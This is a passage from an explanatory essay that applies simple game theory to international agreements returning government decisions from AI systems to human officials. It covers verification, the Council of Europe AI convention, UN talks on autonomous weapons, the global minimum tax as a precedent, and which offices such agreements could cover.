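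Whatever B does, A scores 2 points more by staying automated. B faces the same choice, so both stay automated and score 0, although both would rather score 2. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. An agreement could raise both countries' scores to 2, but either could then raise its own score to 4 by breaking it.

The result changes if the rivalry loss is only 1:

| | B returns to officials | B stays automated |
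|---|---|---|
| A returns to officials | A 2, B 2 | A 1, B 1 |
| A stays automated | A 1, B 1 | A 0, B 0 |

Now A scores 1 point more by going back, whatever B does, so it needs no agreement. In general, a country can reverse automation alone if *v* exceeds *c* + *r*. If *v* lies between *c* and *c* + *r*, both countries do better with an agreement, but each gains by breaking it. If *v* is below *c*, an agreement doesn't help, because people there don't think officials are worth the extra cost even when no rival takes advantage.

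Voters could test a minister who says foreign competition forces the government to keep its AI systems. If that is the real reason, the minister should want an agreement with the competitors. A minister who shows no interest in a workable one probably prefers automation anyway.

Rivals often gain less than the reversing state loses. When a slow port delays a shipment, part of the loss is waste that no other port gains. Suppose A loses 4 by going back alone but B gains only 1. Once both countries have gone back, each scores 2 and would drop to 1 by automating again, so neither wants to break the agreement. This holds whenever the rival's gain is smaller than *v* − *c*. But neither wants to go first, because a country that goes back alone scores −2. Such countries need to reassure each other that they will act together, which is much easier than policing a promise that everybody is tempted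 to break.

The countries may also value human administration differently. If B's leaders like the control that AI systems give them and put no value on human officials, B scores −1 when both countries go back to human administration. A could still pay B between 1 and 2 a year to sign, and both would be better off than if both stayed automated. But B would be strongly tempted to take the money and keep the systems running.

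An agreement doesn't have to include every country. If its members account for a share *m* of the rivalry loss *r* that each of them fears, a member that returns to human decisions still loses (1 − *m*) × *r* to outsiders. With the numbers in the first table, returning is worthwhile once *m* exceeds one half. A country whose main competitors are its neighbours might therefore need only a regional agreement.

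### How quickly cheating has to come to light

A government that expects to deal with the same rivals for decades has a reason to keep its word, since they can automate again if it cheats. Suppose a government values a benefit one year from now at a share *δ* of the same benefit today, and that its rivals need *k* years to discover cheating and then automate for good. Keeping the agreement pays if

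*δ*^*k* ≥ 1 − (*v* − *c*) / *r*

In the first table the right-hand side is one half. With *δ* = 0.9, the agreement holds if cheating is detected within about six and a half years. A government that thinks mostly about the next election might have a *δ* of 0.7, and its rivals would then have to detect cheating within about two years. If better AI raised *r* from 4 to 10, monitoring would have to improve, because even the patient government with *δ* = 0.9 would keep the agreement only if its rivals detected cheating within about two years.

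The main weakness of any such agreement is that compliance would be hard to monitor. Under New START, the nuclear arms treaty that expired in February 2026, American and Russian inspectors could visit each other's bases up to 18 times a year to check missiles and warheads. Outsiders could read a law that requires human decisions, but an inspector in a benefits office would find the same official, screen and signature whether the official had thought about the case or only approved what the system recommended.

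Staff numbers would help verify an agreement. The hypothetical agency with 200,000 disability claims a year needed 83 officials to spend 40 minutes on each. If a country reported ten officials for the same work, they would have less than five minutes per claim, and other states could tell without an inspection that the officials can't be deciding the claims. A government could employ all 83 and let them approve everything unread, but it would save nothing by cheating because it would still pay the running-cost gap.

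Outsiders can observe how quickly a government decides more easily than they can observe who makes the decision. If a permit office approves a factory within four seconds, the applicant knows that no person read the application. A cheating government could hide this by delaying its answer for a few weeks, but it would then lose the speed it cheated to gain. Agreements on customs and permits may therefore be easier to monitor than agreements on work that no outsider sees.

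Inspectors could also test whether officials catch the AI's errors. Airports already test baggage screeners in a similar way, with software that adds fake images of weapons to X-ray pictures. An international body could send a ministry files on invented claimants, with faulty AI recommendations attached, and count how many recommendations the officials corrected. No treaty provides for this, and many governments would hesitate to let foreigners put false files into their systems.

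Unions, journalists and lawyers would probably expose cheating in a democracy before any inspector did. They could do much less in a country that censors its press. Democracies would therefore risk keeping an agreement that autocracies were secretly breaking, and might refuse to sign for that reason.

### Treaties that cover public offices

The nearest thing to a general agreement is the Council of Europe's Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence, which opened for signature in September 2024. The Council of Europe is a human rights organisation of 46 countries and is separate from the EU. Ursula von der Leyen, the European Commission's president, welcomed the convention with the words "The European Artificial Intelligence Act goes global", Eunews reported.

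The convention applies to public authorities and to companies that act for them. Governments that join must provide adequate transparency and oversight and assess the risks of their AI systems. They must also give people whose rights a system significantly affects a way to complain and proper procedural safeguards. The convention's explanatory report gives human review, before or after the decision, as an example of a safeguard. A benefits office could automate every decision and still comply, as long as claimants could challenge the results effectively. The convention excludes national defence and lets governments exempt activities that protect national security.

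Its monitoring is light. Each government must report to a conference of the members within two years of joining and regularly after that. It must also set up a domestic oversight body, but foreign inspectors do not visit.

The convention is not yet in force. It needs five ratifications, including three from Council of Europe member states. In October 2026 the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* listed 20 countries and the EU as signatories. Only the EU had ratified, in May, and its ratification does not count toward the three because it is not a member of the Council of Europe. The signatories include the United States, Britain and Japan, but not China, Russia, India or New Zealand.

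The Council of Europe's 1981 data protection treaty, Convention 108, has more than 50 parties, some of them outside Europe. A 2018 update, Convention 108+, adds a right not to face a significant decision based solely on automated processing unless one's views are taken into consideration. As with Article 22 of the GDPR, a government can set that right aside by passing a law. Even without such a law, the right requires a public office only to consider the person's views, and a human doesn't have to make the decision.

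Convention 108+ has the better monitoring rules, because governments that join must let a committee of members evaluate whether their measures work. But it needs 38 ratifications to take effect and was still a few short in 2025, seven years after it opened for signature.

These treaties don't require any state to accept the burdens of a reversal, so many signatures would be poor evidence that states can agree to accept them. The slow ratification isn't strong evidence that states fear competition either, since parliaments often take years to ratify treaties that impose almost no burden.

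### The talks on autonomous weapons

States have tried to agree on human control of weapons, the area where rivals could punish them most. According to SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute, they have held talks for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a UN treaty that already bans blinding lasers. The talks cover systems that can identify, select and attack a target without an operator's intervention, so an agreement would require nothing of civilian offices.

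Even the stronger drafts did not require a human decision on every shot. In GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), the government experts who prepared the talks provisionally agreed in December 2025 on "context-appropriate human judgement and control". Commanders could provide this by limiting the types of target, the area, the duration and the number of attacks, and by ensuring they could switch the weapon off. Each state would review the legality of its own weapons and could choose whether to exchange experience with other states. Governments should also limit automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine too much, "as much as possible". The draft did not provide for outside inspection.

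The experts adopted their final report on 4 September 2026, after 30 days of formal meetings over three years. It still calls for control and human judgement, but it lost several safeguards on the last day. The United States and Russia forced out a requirement that people review targets chosen by AI, according to a Washington Post report summarised in IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards* (2026). The final text also lost requirements that systems behave predictably and reliably, and one on ethical considerations. *美俄被曝在联合国管控AI武器谈判中弱化安全条款* (谭, 2026), a Chinese account of the same Washington Post report, adds that each country brought about ten lawyers to the closed meeting and that small delegations struggled to keep up with the changes.

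The Pentagon's 2023 directive contains provisions similar to some of those the Americans removed, although the Pentagon was revising it. Perhaps American officials objected less to human judgement than to letting other governments hold them to it. Other states wanted the same freedom. The transcript in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties* shows Russia's delegate supporting human control but arguing that each state should decide its form and methods. In another United Nations transcript, Turkey's delegate stated for the record that the text does not require constant direct control by a person, or the sharing of source code or training data. Without some access to such code or data, outsiders would have trouble checking what a weapon can do on its own.

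Supporters of a treaty hoped for more from the review conference that opened in Geneva on 16 November. Human Rights Watch's *UN talks on killer robots ends with calls for negotiations growing* (2026) had counted a record number of states in favour of negotiating binding rules. Løvold's *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026) reports that a clear majority backed a proposal to negotiate a protocol by 2028. According to Løvold, who supports a treaty, diplomats then replaced "protocol" with "instrument". Russia refused a text that would let them "negotiate" one, and early on Saturday morning they settled on "elaborate" and dropped the reference to prohibitions and restrictions.

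The old mandate asked the experts to "consider and formulate" elements of an instrument "without prejudging its nature", according to the UN's disarmament office (UNODA, 2025). The new one asks for an instrument, which is some progress, but the instrument's legal force is still undecided. The conference works by consensus, so any of the 128 parties can block a text.

Many of the states that favour binding rules have no advanced autonomous weapons and would give up little, so their support doesn't necessarily show that they want human control more than Russia and the United States do. Those two would give up a great deal, and neither could easily check whether the other had complied. In the model, *r* is large and *k* is long, which is the worst combination for an agreement.

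The states that want a treaty could write one without the states that don't. Robert in den Bosch, the chair of the expert group, had warned of such a breakaway treaty, Le Poidevin reported for Reuters in March. Governments did this with landmines in 1997, after talks under the same convention had produced only weak limits. More than 160 countries joined the ban. Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states kept to it while they thought war was unlikely, but in 2025 they gave notice that they would leave because they feared an attack by Russia, which had never joined.

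The two leading AI powers have agreed on one narrow point. In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that people, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. The statement provided for no inspections. But neither country wanted to hand that decision to a machine, so *v* probably exceeded *c* + *r* for both, and each could safely make the promise whether or not the other kept it.

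### How the minimum tax handles countries that stay out

Corporate taxes are a better precedent for civilian offices because states have competed over them. The average tax rate on company profits fell from about 28% in 2000 to about 20% in 2021 across the countries the OECD tracks. In October 2021, more than 130 countries agreed that multinationals with annual revenue above €750 million should pay at least 15% wherever they operate.

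The agreement can work without every country raising its rate. Suppose a French company earns €100 million in a tax haven that charges 5%. France can collect the missing 10%, or €10 million. If the parent company's home country has not joined, other countries where the group operates can collect the money instead. If the haven keeps its 5% rate, the company still pays 15% and the haven gets only a third of the tax, so the haven does better to charge the full 15% itself. In the model's terms, this removes most of what a defector would gain.

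Low-tax countries responded. Bermuda, which had no corporate income tax, introduced one of 15% for large multinationals from 2025, and Ireland, Switzerland and Singapore brought in top-up taxes of their own. The OECD forecast in early 2024 that the minimum would raise $155 billion to $192 billion a year, but companies' first returns were due only in mid-2026. The rules let a company earn some profit at a lower rate if it has staff and buildings in the country, so competition continues in a weaker form. The EU Tax Observatory, a research group in Paris, calculated in its 2024 report that such exceptions had cut the expected revenue by about half.

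The United States Congress never adopted the global minimum tax rules. In 2025 it considered a tax on investors from countries that applied the backup rule to American companies. The other members of the G7 group of rich countries gave way that June, and Congress dropped the tax. In January 2026 the wider group of countries agreed to exempt multinationals with American parents from the two rules that let other countries collect the missing tax. These companies still pay the top-up taxes that low-tax countries charge on profits earned there, and the United States has its own minimum tax on foreign profits, generally at a lower rate.

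The minimum tax agreement survived the defection of the United States, its largest defector, by exempting American companies. Most other members kept the tax, perhaps because those companies still pay close to the minimum in many countries. An agreement to keep humans administering government might survive an American refusal in a similar way, but only if enough of the competitive pressure to automate came from its own members.

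The global minimum corporate tax works partly because profits appear in audited accounts and any member can collect what another has left untaxed. No country can collect the wages that a foreign customs service saved by automating. The nearest equivalent would be to refuse benefits that depend on trust. For example, many countries give faster clearance to each other's approved traders, and they could limit this to approvals reviewed by a person. Courts already have a similar power under the 2019 Hague convention on foreign judgments, which lets them refuse to enforce a judgment if the procedure was incompatible with their own country's basic principles of fairness. A court might decide that a trial without a human judge fails that test.

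### Which offices an agreement could cover

The exposure test gives a rough value of *r* for each function. That value, together with how easily outsiders could notice a breach, suggests where an agreement is worth pursuing.

| Function | Exposure | Could outsiders notice a breach? | What an agreement could add |
|---|---|---|---|
| Welfare, most courts, policing | Very low to low | Partly, from staff numbers | Little, because a state can act alone |
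| Tax collection | Low to medium | Partly | Some, on top of the minimum tax |
| Customs and business permits | Medium | Often, from the speed of replies | The most, even among neighbours only |
| Intelligence analysis | Fairly high | No | Almost nothing |
| Battlefield decisions | High if war is likely | Seldom before a war | Narrow promises, as on nuclear weapons |
| Cyber defence | Very high | No | Almost nothing, because criminals sign no treaties |

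An agreement to keep officials deciding welfare cases would be easy to reach but would change little, since any country that wanted this could already do it. It might still help politically, because a later minister could not claim that rivals were about to gain from the country's slow pension office. At the other end of the table, a treaty would require states to trust one another where a mistake is most dangerous.

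Customs is the most promising area for such an agreement. Singapore's port competes for transit cargo with Tanjung Pelepas, a Malaysian port less than an hour's drive away. In 2000 the shipping company Maersk moved its regional hub from Singapore to Tanjung Pelepas, mainly to cut costs. If Singapore alone had a person decide every customs case, more shipping companies might leave. If Malaysia adopted the same rule, much of that risk would disappear, and companies that use both ports would soon notice if either country broke it.

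Indonesia and Thailand also have ports and could profit by staying out of an agreement. Whether Singapore and its treaty partner could ignore them depends on how much of Singapore's cargo would move there, which the port authority could estimate better than a treaty negotiator. Both governments would also have to want human officials in charge of customs. Few voters anywhere have asked for that, and people angry about AI government seem more likely to care who decides their pensions.
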